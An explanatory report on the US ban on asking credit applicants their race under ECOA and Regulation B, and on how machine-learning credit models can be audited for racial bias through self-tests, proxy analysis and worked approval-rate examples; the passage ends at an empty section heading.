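# The ban on asking credit applicants their race, and how AI credit models can be tested for bias

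## Why does testing a credit model for racial bias require data on race?

A credit model is a formula that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. Developers build one by running a training algorithm on records of which past borrowers defaulted. The algorithm, as *Big Data and Discrimination* describes it, returns a function that links characteristics such as income and credit score to a probability of default. The lender applies that function to new applicants, approves those whose estimated risk is low enough, and often charges the riskier borrowers more.

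The main US law against discrimination in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which at first covered only sex and marital status. Congress added race and several other grounds in 1976. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve Board wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, took over in 2011, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under these rules, a lender may not use an applicant's race in its credit model and, except for mortgages and a few other cases, may not ask for it. Outside those exceptions, a lender that complies has no record of its applicants' race, so it cannot directly check from its own records whether the model rejects Black applicants more often than white ones.

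Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. A loan officer who demands a larger deposit from Black applicants commits it, and so does a developer who builds a model that subtracts points for being Black. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, a lender might reject everyone with an unpaid phone bill in collections, whatever their race. If a larger share of Black applicants have such bills, the rule rejects them at a higher rate, and the question becomes whether the lender needs it. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes the steps of a disparate impact lawsuit. The plaintiff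 identifies a specific policy with a disproportionately adverse effect, the lender may respond that business necessity justifies it, and the plaintiff may answer that the lender refused a less discriminatory alternative. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims in employment and housing but has never ruled on them under ECOA. Regulation B included the standard, under the name "effects test", until the CFPB removed it in 2026.

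Disparate treatment and disparate impact also require different evidence. A reviewer can catch crude disparate treatment by reading the list of inputs. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. A former regulator told them that lenders often sort candidate variables into green, yellow and red lists, with the red ones banned from models. But reviewers also check whether a harmless-looking variable correlates strongly with race, which requires data on race. A disparate impact analysis needs that data from the start because it compares outcomes between racial groups.

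### How a model without race still produces disparities

Many lawful inputs to credit models differ between racial groups. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit-bureau files to Census data and found large racial gaps in credit scores that emerge by age 25 and persist through life, mostly because of delinquencies in young adulthood. The gaps remain after controlling for income, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, and the missed payments typically begin with small items such as phone or utility bills. A model that relies on payment history will therefore tend to give Black applicants lower scores on average, even if race is not an input.

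Removing a proxy for race from a model is hard because several inputs can together act as a proxy even when none does alone. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which the legal scholar Gillis trained a model to predict race from the variables in mortgage data. Together, those variables predicted race better than zip code, the standard example of a proxy for race. A flexible machine-learning model can pick up combinations that a reviewer checking one variable at a time would miss.

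Indirect cues to race also affect language models. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) had five models set interest rates, and one version of the prompt gave the name of the applicant's university instead of the applicant's race. Large differences in the average rate remained when the prompt contained only the university's name and a credit score. This experiment with prompts doesn't show how much such a cue would matter in a lender's working system, where the model would have a full application.

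The training data can also leave people out. About 7 million US adults, or 2.7%, had no credit record in 2020, according to American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*. The CFPB has cut its estimate for 2010 from 25.9 million to 13.5 million, though the older figure still circulates. It also raised its estimate of people who have a record but no score by almost the same amount, so the total without a score changed little. Earlier CFPB research had found that Black and Hispanic consumers were more likely than white or Asian consumers to have no record or no score. Models generally make worse predictions for a group when the training data has fewer examples from it.

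Rejected applicants are also missing from the data, since nobody observes whether they would have repaid. Lenders usually fill this gap with assumptions about how those applicants would have behaved, a practice known as reject inference. Rambachan and Roth, whom Kumar and colleagues also discuss, showed that under certain conditions the resulting bias favours the group that past lenders mistreated. If loan officers held Black applicants to a higher standard, those they approved were unusually likely to repay, and a model trained on them may favour Black applicants. *Input Fallacy* (2022) lists two more sources of unfairness: training a model to predict a biased human decision, and measuring the outcome of interest badly.

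A model's errors can also differ by group even when the data look ample. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that a large online lending platform made in 2019, with race estimated from names and addresses. Its test assumes that if a lender prices risk correctly, loans should earn roughly the same return in every group. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers; loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same inputs, without using race or sex. It underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Black borrowers therefore got cheaper loans than their risk warranted, and women paid too much.

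Adding estimated race and sex to the substitute model removed these errors but barely changed its overall accuracy, which rose from 0.665 to 0.667 on the usual measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer who checked only that number would have missed the problem. The audit covers the price of loans that the platform made, so it cannot detect unfair refusals. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, found a different kind of unequal accuracy. Their machine-learning model predicted default better than a widely used credit score did, particularly for young, low-income and minority borrowers, whose files hold poorer data, and these groups' credit standing improved as a result. Nobody could have determined the direction of either error from a list of inputs.

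### One thousand applicants

If a lender approves 100 of 200 Black applicants (50%) and 560 of 800 white applicants (70%), its adverse impact ratio is 50/70, or 0.71. The often-cited "80% rule" from employment cases would flag this ratio because it is below 0.8. Credit has no official equivalent, and a lawyer told Black and colleagues that regulators had still not provided a concrete metric. Sample size matters too. With 1,000 applicants, the 20-point gap is more than five standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation, but with 100 applicants the same gap would be less than two standard errors.

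Without the race column, the lender sees only that it approved 660 of 1,000 applicants. That total fits the split just described, but it would be the same if the lender had approved 660 white applicants and no Black ones, for a ratio of zero, or all 200 Black applicants and 460 white ones, for a ratio of 1.74. The lender does not know that 200 of its applicants are Black. As Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2020) write in *Awareness in Practice*, "Organizations cannot address demographic disparities that they cannot see." The lender has to get the missing data from the applicants themselves or estimate it from surname and address, as many lenders do.

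Even with the column restored, the ratio of 0.71 does not prove unlawful discrimination. Coots and colleagues point out that lower approval rates may reflect differences in creditworthiness, and higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare qualified applicants. Identifying who was qualified requires repayment data. The table shows two invented versions of the same lender that differ only in how many of the Black applicants would have repaid.

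| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 200 | 800 |
| Approved | 100 (50%) | 560 (70%) |
| Version A: would repay | 100 | 600 |
| Version A: approved among those who would repay | 90 (90%) | 540 (90%) |
| Version B: would repay | 150 | 600 |
| Version B: approved among those who would repay | 90 (60%) | 540 (90%) |

In version A, the lender approves 90% of the applicants who would repay in each group, and overall approval rates differ because the groups differ in how likely their applicants are to repay. In version B, the two groups are equally likely to repay, but the lender approves only 60% of the Black applicants who would repay, compared with 90% of the white ones. The adverse impact ratio is 0.71 in both versions. Researchers call the test in the table equality of opportunity, which requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval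 whatever their group.

Version A passes that test but fails another sensible one, which is whether an approval signals the same level of risk in each group. Of the applicants it approves, 90% of Black applicants repay, compared with 96% of white applicants. When repayment rates differ between groups, a model generally cannot both treat good risks equally across groups and make predictions that mean the same thing for each group. Even with perfect data, an auditor would have to decide which matters more.

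A real auditor would have to guess at the "would repay" rows for the 340 applicants this lender rejected, even if the lender knew their race, because they never had a loan to repay. A good ratio also doesn't prove that a lender treats applicants fairly. *Black Loans Matter* (Weber, Botros and colleagues, 2020), a paper from IBM and the bank Wells Fargo, gives a hypothetical in which a lender approves 80% of one type of Black applicant and 20% of another, but 60% and 40% of the matching types of white applicant. If the types are equally common, both groups have a 50% approval rate and the ratio is a perfect 1, even though applicants who are alike in everything but race have very different chances of approval.

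### Collecting, using and checking

The term "race-blind" blurs three acts that the law handles separately: collecting data on race, whether by asking applicants or in some other way; using it to decide who gets a loan and at what price; and using it afterward to compare decisions across groups. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* covers collection. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars a creditor from considering race in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law permits or requires it. Under a narrow exception, a creditor may ask about race for a self-test, a voluntary study of its own compliance, but may not consider the answers when evaluating creditworthiness.

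Collecting data on a trait is legally distinct from using it in a credit decision. A lender may use an applicant's age in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that being 62 or older never counts against the applicant. Mortgage lenders must collect data on race but may not use it in lending decisions, so the data serve only to check for bias.

Many lenders keep the same separation inside the firm. One team builds the model and never sees demographic data, while another holds the data and runs the tests. Black and colleagues heard a good deal of frustration about this. One engineer described model builders who were told to change a model but could not see the analysis behind the order, so they did not know what to change. Another lender gives its developers an automatic tool that estimates a model's bias without showing them anyone's race. It also limits how many times they may run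 the tool, because a developer who tested 150 versions of a model could infer the demographic information, and the firm would then have trouble arguing that it had only been checking for bias.

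## What may a lender ask about race, and what may it not?

Under § 1002.5(a) of Regulation B, a lender may request any information in connection with a credit transaction, subject to the limits that follow. It may ask about income, debts, immigration status and the number and ages of an applicant's dependents, but not whether the applicant plans to have children. Under § 1002.5(b) in the CFPB's current text, a lender "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. This ban also protects "any other person" connected with the transaction, such as a co-signer.

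The CFPB rewrote Regulation B in April 2026 but kept the ban in § 1002.5(b). It removed the effects test, narrowed the rule against discouraging applicants, and restricted special purpose credit programs, which lend to people who meet set eligibility criteria. The July edition of *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a manual for the CFPB's examiners, still lists the ban.

The ban came from the Federal Reserve, not Congress, according to *Fair Lending* (2008), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate by race, and the Fed added the ban on asking about it in Regulation B. The CFPB inherited the regulation, so it could presumably repeal the ban by ordinary rulemaking, without a new statute. In 1999 the Fed proposed letting lenders collect the data voluntarily, but in 2003 it kept the ban, partly because it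 feared that some lenders would misuse the answers. When Congress has legislated on collecting the data, it has required lenders to ask, first many mortgage lenders in 1989 and then small-business lenders in 2010.

### Inquiring and inferring

Section 1002.5(b) bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race but does not mention inferring it. On a plain reading, a lender that guesses an applicant's race from her surname and address does not violate the ban.

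Official summaries of the ban are often broader than its text. The CFPB's manual for examiners says that creditors may not "request or collect" the information, and GAO described the rule as also covering "documenting" it. *Recent ECOA amendments allow lenders an exception for self-testing* (Severson-Meyer, 2003), a Minneapolis Fed guide for banks, says that lenders may not note an applicant's race. A compliance officer who relied on these summaries might worry about storing an estimate of an applicant's race. But the summaries are not the law, and GAO found that federal examiners' guidance let them assume that an applicant was Hispanic from a last name, or probably Black from a census tract. The narrow reading of the ban seems better, though the regulation does not expressly settle the point. For marital status, the official commentary allows questions that may reveal the answer indirectly,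 such as whether the applicant owes alimony, but it has no matching comment for race.

Whichever reading is right, § 1002.6 still bars the lender from using an estimate of race in the credit decision.

### The exceptions

Most of the exceptions apply when another rule requires a lender to collect data on race. A lender must ask about race on certain home loans and, from 2028, on certain small-business loans. It may also ask if a court or an enforcement agency requires the data to monitor compliance, for instance under a settlement. State and local laws can require lenders to ask too. A loan broker may ask on behalf of a lender that has to report the answers.

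A lender may also request otherwise restricted information to determine whether someone qualifies for a special purpose credit program. This exception is now of little use for asking about race because the April 2026 rule, according to the CFPB's summary, prohibits creditors from using race, color, national origin or sex as the common characteristic of the people such a program serves.

Other exceptions spare lenders near a reporting threshold from repeatedly adding and removing the question about race as their duties change from year to year. A mortgage lender that reported data under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) in any of the past five years may keep asking about race on certain loans for which it no longer has to ask. A lender that crosses a reporting threshold in the first year of a two-year test may start asking in the second.

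For sex, an application form may offer titles such as Ms. or Mr. if it tells the applicant that choosing one is optional. Only the remaining exception, for self-tests, lets an ordinary consumer lender ask about race on its own initiative.

### Home loans

The Fed first required mortgage lenders to ask about race in 1976 because of concerns about discrimination in that market. The requirement is now in the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, which covers applications for loans to buy or refinance a main home, where the home secures the loan. The lender must ask for the applicant's ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age, and must explain that the federal government wants the information to monitor compliance with anti-discrimination law.

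The applicant may refuse to answer. The lender then notes the refusal and, as far as possible, records the person's ethnicity, race and sex from appearance or surname. It must warn applicants that it will do this. A video call counts as a meeting in person, while an online application without video counts as one sent by mail. If a mailed form leaves the answers blank, the lender need not make a special request for them, so even a lender that is required to ask can end up with incomplete data.

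The duty in § 1002.13 does not cover loans for vacation homes or rental units, or most home-equity lines, home-improvement loans and debt-consolidation loans. HMDA's regulation requires covered lenders to collect and report race, ethnicity and sex for certain loans secured by a dwelling, including some that § 1002.13 leaves out. The CFPB exempted institutions with assets of $59 million or less at the end of 2025 from collecting HMDA data in 2026. A lender subject to § 1002.13 but not to HMDA keeps the data it collects and does not have to report it.

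A change to the mortgage form shows how strictly the ban applies outside its exceptions. From January 2018, HMDA lenders had to let applicants choose subcategories such as Mexican, Puerto Rican or Cuban. Before then, no rule required those subcategories, so a lender that had to ask whether an applicant was Hispanic would have broken the ban by also asking whether she was Cuban, as the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B) Ethnicity and Race Information Collection* (2017) explains. The CFPB had to issue a special notice so that lenders could introduce the new question a year early.

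### Small-business loans

Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires lenders to collect data on applications from small businesses, including those owned by women or minorities. The CFPB did not finish its rule until 2023. Lenders then sued in three jurisdictions, and courts suspended the deadlines for the lenders in those cases. The CFPB's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on May 1, is a much narrower version of the rule.

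Under the new rule, a lender must collect the data if it made at least 1,000 covered small-business loans in each of the two preceding calendar years. The 2023 threshold was 100. A small business is now one with gross annual revenue of $1 million or less, down from $5 million. Collection starts on January 1, 2028, and the first reports follow in 2029. The rule excludes farm loans, Farm Credit System lenders, loans of $1,000 or less, and merchant cash advances, in which a business typically gets cash now for a share of its future sales.

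The threshold is based on loans made, not applications received. In an example from the CFPB's *§ 1002.105 Covered financial institutions and exempt institutions*, a lender that receives 1,100 applications and makes 900 loans in each year has no duty to collect the data. A single year above the threshold does not trigger the duty either. In another CFPB example, a lender that makes 990 loans in 2026, 1,020 in 2027 and 990 in each of the next two years stays outside the rule throughout.

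The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* puts the number of covered lenders at about 280, down from about 2,500. The proportion of data lost should be much smaller, because small-business lending is concentrated in large institutions. The CFPB estimates that lenders above the new threshold account for 92 to 93% of loan volume, compared with 94 to 95% for those above the old one, according to FBT Gibbons' *CFPB Narrows Section 1071 Rule Reshaping Coverage for Small Business Lenders*. Those figures reflect only the change in threshold, and the lower revenue cap and the excluded products remove further loans.

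The CFPB dropped the price of the loan and the reasons for denial from the data lenders must report. For anyone outside the lender, the lack of these fields may matter more than the lack of data from exempt lenders. An outside researcher could compare approval rates but could not check whether Black owners paid more for similar loans. The lender could still check this because it knows its own prices. The CFPB has not yet decided how to publish the data, but it intends to warn users that the data alone generally cannot show whether a lender complied with the law, because they omit legitimate credit-risk considerations.

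A lender below the threshold may choose to ask about race. If it has not recently been subject to the rule or come close to the threshold, § 1002.5(a)(4)(ix) requires it to follow the same procedures as a covered lender, and the sections it lists include those on reporting. But the official commentary seems to treat reporting as optional for lenders that collect the data voluntarily. A small lender that wanted the data only for its own use would need advice on whether it must report it.

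### The firewall

Section 1071 also keeps the answers away from the people who decide on the loan. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.108 Firewall*, an employee who takes part in a decision on an application may not see that applicant's answers about its owners' race, ethnicity and sex. This covers an underwriter who recommends a denial and a committee member who is outvoted. Section 1002.13, which covers mortgages, has no such rule, and the loan officer may be the person who writes down the applicant's race.

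The exception to the firewall is wide. A lender may give a decision-maker access if that person's duties might require seeing the answers, and it may make this judgment for a whole job category, such as all small-business loan officers. It does not have to hire staff, upgrade its systems or analyse whether separation was feasible. But it must tell applicants that someone involved in the decision may see their answers. The CFPB declined to weaken the firewall further in 2026, according to *CFPB Scales Back the Small Business Credit Data Collection Rule*, by the law firm Moore & Van Allen.

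The firewall does little to keep the data from a credit model or its builders. It applies to employees and officers who help decide specific applications, and the commentary excludes designing or programming computer systems from that role. A developer could therefore see the answers without breaching the firewall. If software approves a loan with no human involved, there is no employee for the firewall to cover. In both cases, the protection comes from the § 1002.6 ban on using race.

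### The position by product

| Product | Required to ask about race | Allowed to ask | Barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage to buy or refinance a main home | Yes | Already required | No |
| Other loan secured by a home | If HMDA covers both lender and loan | Self-test; some current and recent HMDA reporters | Otherwise |
| Car loan | No | Self-test | Otherwise |
| Credit card | No | Self-test | Otherwise |
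| Personal loan | No | Self-test | Otherwise |
| Small-business loan | From January 1, 2028, for covered loans by lenders above the threshold | Self-test; voluntary collection under the Section 1071 procedures | Otherwise |

The car loans, credit cards and personal loans in the table are consumer products. The table omits court orders, agreements with enforcement agencies and state laws, any of which can require a lender to collect the data on any product.

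### How a self-test works

The Fed added the self-test exception in 2003, when it decided to keep the ban. A lender may ask any applicant about race for a self-test that meets the requirements of § 1002.15. When it asks, it must make four disclosures, orally or in writing:

1. The applicant does not have to answer.
2. The lender is asking in order to monitor its own compliance with ECOA.
3. Federal law forbids the lender to discriminate on the basis of the answer, or of a refusal to answer.
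4. If the lender plans to fill in missing answers from appearance or surname, it will do so.

The study must then fit a definition in the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*. The lender must design and use the study specifically to determine how well the lender complies with ECOA or Regulation B. The study must also create information that the lender does not have and could not derive from its loan files or other credit records. The standard example is sending out testers, who pose as borrowers and differ only in race, and comparing how staff treat them. The commentary also mentions surveys of mortgage applicants.

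A self-test must produce new information, which excludes much of what a data scientist would call testing, including statistical analysis of existing loan files or HMDA data. A mortgage lender that already has its applicants' race on file therefore gets no protection under § 1002.15 when it studies its own approvals. Estimating race from the names and addresses in existing files appears to be excluded too, since the estimates come from those files. Other protections, such as attorney-client privilege, may still apply.

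Severson-Meyer lists further conditions that the Fed attached when it adopted the exception. The lender must keep the answers apart from its loan files, analyse them promptly and use them only for the test. It also needs a written plan that sets out the purpose, method and timing of the test, the area and loan types it covers, and who will do the work.

In return, the lender gets a privilege, a legal right to withhold the results. Government agencies cannot obtain or use them in an examination or investigation under ECOA, and applicants cannot use them in an ECOA lawsuit. The privilege covers the new data, the analysis and the draft reports. It does not cover the loan files, the fact that the lender ran a test, or the test's date and method.

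If the results show that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender keeps the privilege only by taking corrective action. It must identify the policy or practice that probably caused the violation, assess how far the problem extends, and take steps reasonably likely to fix it. If the test identifies an applicant whom the lender probably wronged, the lender owes that person a remedy, which may mean an offer of credit and compensation for losses. The lender does not have to search its other files for more victims. Taking these steps is not an admission of a violation. If an opponent disputes whether the lender did enough, a judge may inspect the privileged documents in private.

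A lender can lose the privilege in other ways:

- It voluntarily discloses any part of the results to an applicant, a government agency or the public.
- It uses the results to defend itself against a charge of discrimination.
- It cannot produce the records of the test that Regulation B requires it to keep.

A lender can safely share the test results with an outside auditor, mention that a test took place, or offer a loan to someone it had turned down, provided the offer does not reveal what the test found. Once a court has found a violation, or the lender has admitted one, the other side may obtain the results only for use in setting the penalty or remedy.

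The privilege also applies only under federal credit law. If an applicant sues only under a state's fair lending statute, § 1002.15 does not protect the results, so the applicant can use the lender's own study as evidence. The lender can ask the court to limit who sees the results, and nobody who obtains them through the state case may use them in a later ECOA case.

### An online lender surveys its applicants

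A hypothetical online lender uses a machine-learning model to decide on applications for unsecured personal loans. The lender suspects that the model, or the staff who can override it, may treat Black applicants worse, and it wants to ask applicants their race.

A lender may ask about race if it meets the conditions above. A sensible lender would ask after the decision, on a separate page that shows the four disclosures, and store the answers in a database that neither the model nor the loan staff can read. Regulation B does not set a time for asking, but asking afterward makes it much harder to allege that the answer affected the decision.

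The privilege should protect both the answers and the analysis that matches them to the model's decisions, because nobody could produce that analysis from the loan files alone. A plaintiff could still obtain the applications, scores and approval records, estimate each applicant's race from name and address, and run a rough version of the same study.

If the company announced that its self-test had found no racial bias, it would disclose part of the results and lose the privilege for all of them. It is less certain whether the company could show the results to a bank that buys its loans, since the regulation mentions disclosure to applicants, agencies and the public but not to business partners.

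A bigger uncertainty dates from the April 2026 amendments to Regulation B, which state that ECOA does not recognise disparate impact. A self-test has to measure compliance with ECOA. The survey still does so if it checks whether staff override the model's rejections more often for white applicants than for Black applicants with the same score, because that is a test for disparate treatment. It is less clear whether a survey that only compares approval rates between groups qualifies. The company could argue that it does, because a large gap is a warning sign of disparate treatment, for instance where a developer chose an input as a stand-in for race. The argument seems reasonable, but the amendments left the definition of a self-test unchanged and did not address the question. The company's position is weaker still if its real aim is to comply with a state law on disparate impact, because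 a study of compliance with other laws is not privileged.

The company may ask about race only for a self-test that meets the requirements of § 1002.15. If its survey does not qualify, the company would lose the privilege and may also have broken the ban by asking. It is unclear whether failing to take corrective action would also break the ban. Severson-Meyer counts corrective action among the requirements of a self-test, whereas the CFPB's commentary describes it as a condition of the privilege. ECOA allows punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual lawsuit and, in a class action, up to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A careful lawyer would therefore want the written plan to state that the test is for disparate treatment.

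Recording race for applicants who do not answer raises a further problem. The fourth disclosure implies that a lender may do this from a surname, which is all an online lender can use because it cannot see applicants. But the surname is already in the application file, so an opponent could argue that race labels based on it are not new information, and that the privilege does not cover the part of the analysis that relies on them.

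### What non-response does to the result

The company cannot require an answer, and the people who reply may differ from those who do not. Suppose it has 10,000 applicants, 2,000 Black and 8,000 white. It approves 50% of the Black applicants and 70% of the white ones, so the true adverse impact ratio is 0.71. The survey gets answers from 40% of the approved applicants but only 20% of the rejected ones, who have less reason to help the company.

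The table compares two ways those 3,320 answers could arise. In the first, Black and white applicants with the same outcome are equally likely to reply. In the second, 10% of rejected Black applicants reply, compared with about 24% of rejected white applicants.

| | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 5,600 of 8,000 (70%) | 0.71 |
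| Respondents, equal reply rates | 400 of 600 (67%) | 2,240 of 2,720 (82%) | 0.81 |
| The same, after correction | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
| Respondents, unequal reply rates | 400 of 500 (80%) | 2,240 of 2,820 (79%) | 1.01 |
| The same, after correction | 67% | 66% | 1.01 |

If race doesn't affect whether applicants reply, the survey produces a ratio of 0.81, which would just pass the 80% rule. The company can correct this error because it knows whom it approved and can see that rejected applicants are underrepresented among the replies. Counting each approved respondent 2.5 times and each rejected respondent five times gives the true ratio of 0.71.

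When reply rates are unequal, the survey suggests that the company treats the two groups alike, and the same reweighting does not correct this. The company cannot detect the problem from its response rates, because they are 40% and 20% in both cases. It would have to know the race of the people who did not answer. It could estimate their race from names and addresses, but the survey was supposed to replace such estimates.

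A higher response rate would reduce the possible error, but the company has few ways to raise it because it must tell everyone that the question is optional and may not penalise a refusal. Covered small-business lenders will face the same difficulty from 2028. They must maintain procedures reasonably designed to obtain answers, but according to Cooley, the CFPB no longer automatically treats a low response rate as a sign that the lender discouraged people from replying.

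### How often do lenders use the exception?

Public evidence on how often lenders run self-tests is thin, and there seems to be no official count. Section 1002.15 does not require a lender to report a self-test to anyone. An examiner may ask whether a lender has run one, because that fact is not privileged, but the answer would normally stay within the examination.

The nearest evidence on how common these surveys are is indirect. GAO interviewed researchers, regulators, banks and consumer groups in 2007 and 2008, and many expected that few lenders, if any, would collect race data voluntarily, because lenders would fear closer supervision and lawsuits. Those interviews concerned the Fed's abandoned proposal for open-ended collection, not self-tests. The self-test privilege removes some of that fear, but lenders still face the risk of state lawsuits and the cost of corrective action. Many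 lenders today estimate race from surnames and addresses, which is consistent with the prediction because they would have less reason to do so if surveys were common.

Some people GAO interviewed also expected that the lenders who volunteered would have good compliance programs, and that lenders with weak programs would have no incentive to collect the data. If the same is true of self-tests, the lenders most likely to discriminate are the least likely to run them.

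## Why was the ban kept, and has its reasoning held up?

The Federal Reserve kept the ban in 2003 mainly because it feared that lenders who recorded an applicant's race would use it against her. In 1996 it had conceded that two decades of mortgage lending showed no sign of this. Nobody seems to have measured how much discrimination the ban prevents, which is hard to do because the ban stops lenders from collecting most of the necessary data. The reasoning also looks weaker for lenders that use a model rather than loan officers, because they can leave race out of the model's inputs.

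### The Fed's two attempts to lift the ban

After Congress added race to ECOA in 1976, the Fed required mortgage lenders to record applicants' race and forbade other lenders to ask for it. The Federal Reserve Board (1996) dates the ban to 1977, though GAO gives 1976. The Fed reasoned that lenders could not discriminate using data they did not have, and that the ban would emphasise that race and sex have no place in a credit decision.

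On April 26, 1995, the Fed proposed to let lenders collect the data voluntarily for any kind of credit. Regulators were then revising the rules on how banks serve their communities, and there were concerns about lending to small businesses and farms. Lenders would not have had to report the data, and they could not have filled in an answer based on appearance if an applicant declined to give one. Nearly 70% of the roughly 250 comment letters opposed the change, and most of those came from lenders and their trade associations. Lenders also wrote about half of the letters in support. Some wanted to check their own compliance, and some wanted a single application form for several products.

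The Fed withdrew the proposal in December 1996 and left the matter to Congress. It thought the ban had probably prevented discrimination in at least some transactions. But mortgage lenders had been collecting the data for nearly twenty years, and the Fed saw "no indication from this experience that data collection increases the potential for discrimination."

In March 1998, as part of a general review of Regulation B, the Fed asked whether it should reconsider the ban, because the Justice Department and some bank regulators kept pointing to anecdotal evidence of discrimination in small-business lending. Opinion split about evenly. In June 1999 the Fed's staff recommended removing the ban, according to the Federalist Society's *Federal Reserve Contemplates Reg. B Changes*. The Fed published the formal proposal in the Federal Register on August 16, 1999. Bogen and colleagues date this second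 proposal to 1998, but that was the year of the request for comments.

In *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1999), the Federal Reserve Board admitted that lifting the ban would give loan officers information they might otherwise lack, and so an opportunity to discriminate. But on balance it favoured voluntary collection, because lenders could gather data on the products where they suspected a problem. More than 600 commenters addressed the idea. The Justice Department, the housing department, most of the federal bank regulators, small businesses, consumer groups and a few banks supported it, while most of the industry opposed it.

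The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003), published on March 18, kept the ban and added the exception for self-tests, rejecting the position of most of the agencies that enforce the law. The Fed had changed its mind since 1999. It gave more weight to risks it had already listed, and it now had a narrower way to let willing lenders collect the data. It did not cite new evidence of misuse to explain the change.

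The Fed also rejected an argument from some members of Congress that ECOA itself forbids asking applicants their race. ECOA lists certain personal questions that a lender may ask, and they inferred that it prohibits the rest. The Fed replied that the list exists instead to let lenders use the answers in the credit decision, as when a lender asks about marital status to determine property rights. On that reading, the ban is the regulator's own policy choice.

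### Would lenders misuse the answers?

The Fed argued in 2003 that restricting lenders' access to information about race helps reduce discrimination. If lenders could collect it for any purpose, they might, for instance, ask only some applicants their race. Some commenters added the ban was already working, because loan officers often did not know an applicant's race.

Lenders often already know an applicant's race. Three researchers told GAO that small-business lending typically happens face to face, so a loan officer would learn nothing new by writing down the owner's race. Others replied that the person who makes the decision may never meet the applicant, and a Fed official pointed out that lenders offered credit cards largely by mail. The ban therefore withholds the most information in remote lending, which now includes online lending. Even there, a lender that wanted to discriminate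 could estimate race from names and addresses.

GAO found no evidence that lenders had used HMDA data to discriminate. The regulators and researchers it interviewed generally attributed this to public reporting and regulatory reviews. The mortgage record is therefore better evidence for mandatory, public collection than for the voluntary collection the Fed proposed, since lenders could have kept the data private under both of the Fed's proposals. The record is also limited because mortgage officers often met their applicants, so they may have learned little from the race box on the form.

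GAO also noted that the Fed could have reduced the risk by setting minimum procedures, such as keeping the data separate from underwriting files. This objection is hard to answer because the Fed required that safeguard for self-tests in the same 2003 rule.

Automated lending changes the argument again. Morse and Pence (2020), in *Technological Innovation and Discrimination in Household Finance*, conclude that replacing human discretion with algorithms reduces "taste-based" discrimination, which comes from prejudice. But they warn that complex, opaque algorithms can facilitate statistical discrimination, in which a lender treats membership of a group, or a stand-in for it, as a sign of risk. The ban on asking suits prejudice better than statistical discrimination. A loan officer cannot forget an applicant's race after reading it on a form, but a lender can collect that information and leave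 it out of a model's training data, and an auditor can confirm that it did. The lender also needs data on race to find out whether the model is inferring race from other variables.

### Would applicants object to the question?

According to Bogen and colleagues, lenders warned in the 1990s that asking about race might deter some minority applicants. Other commenters called the question an intrusion on privacy, or predicted that applicants would suspect lenders of using the answers to discriminate. Some lenders expected to lose offended customers to competitors that did not ask.

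These worries are plausible, but the Fed's notices contain no estimate of how many people the question would discourage. Making the answer optional, as the Fed proposed in 1999, helps applicants who do not want to reveal their race, but it does less for those who suspect that refusing will count against them, even if the lender promises it won't.

The fear of losing customers by asking about race applies only when some lenders ask and others do not. A borrower who dislikes the question on a mortgage form will find it at the next covered lender too. The objection therefore supports a uniform rule, which could equally require every lender to ask. The Fed did not include offence or deterrence among its own reasons in 2003.

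### Would voluntary data have been useful?

Many of the ban's critics agreed with the Fed on this point. Lenders could have collected data over different periods and for different products, used their own definitions of a minority-owned business, and stopped whenever collection no longer suited them. GAO raised the possibility that a lender would "cherry-pick" by gathering data only on loans it expected to reflect well on it. Regulators could not have used such data to compare lenders the way they do with mortgage data.

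The Fed could have set standards for the data. A senior Fed official told GAO that doing so would have undermined the voluntary nature of the proposal, because examiners would have had to check that lenders followed the standards. Many consumer groups accepted that voluntary data had limits but endorsed collecting it as a first step toward a requirement.

Voluntary data may still help a single lender even if it can't be used to compare lenders. A company that asks all its personal-loan applicants the same question can compare its own approval rates across groups, though non-response remains a problem. Regulators should not rely on voluntary data because it is weak, but that is a poor reason to forbid lenders to collect it. Banks also worried that plaintiffs would sue them using unreliable figures, but a bank with that worry could have chosen not to collect the data.

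The Fed's 2003 compromise was the self-test exception, for lenders that wanted to check themselves. When GAO asked about it in 2008, federal bank regulators generally said that very few lenders, if any, used self-tests, and none of the banking trade associations knew of one that did. Bankers thought that regulators or the public might obtain the results despite the privilege. GAO inferred that even fewer lenders would have collected data under the 1999 proposal, which offered no such protection. That seems right, but the low use of self-tests also means that the compromise had produced hardly any data by 2008.

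### Who would pay for it?

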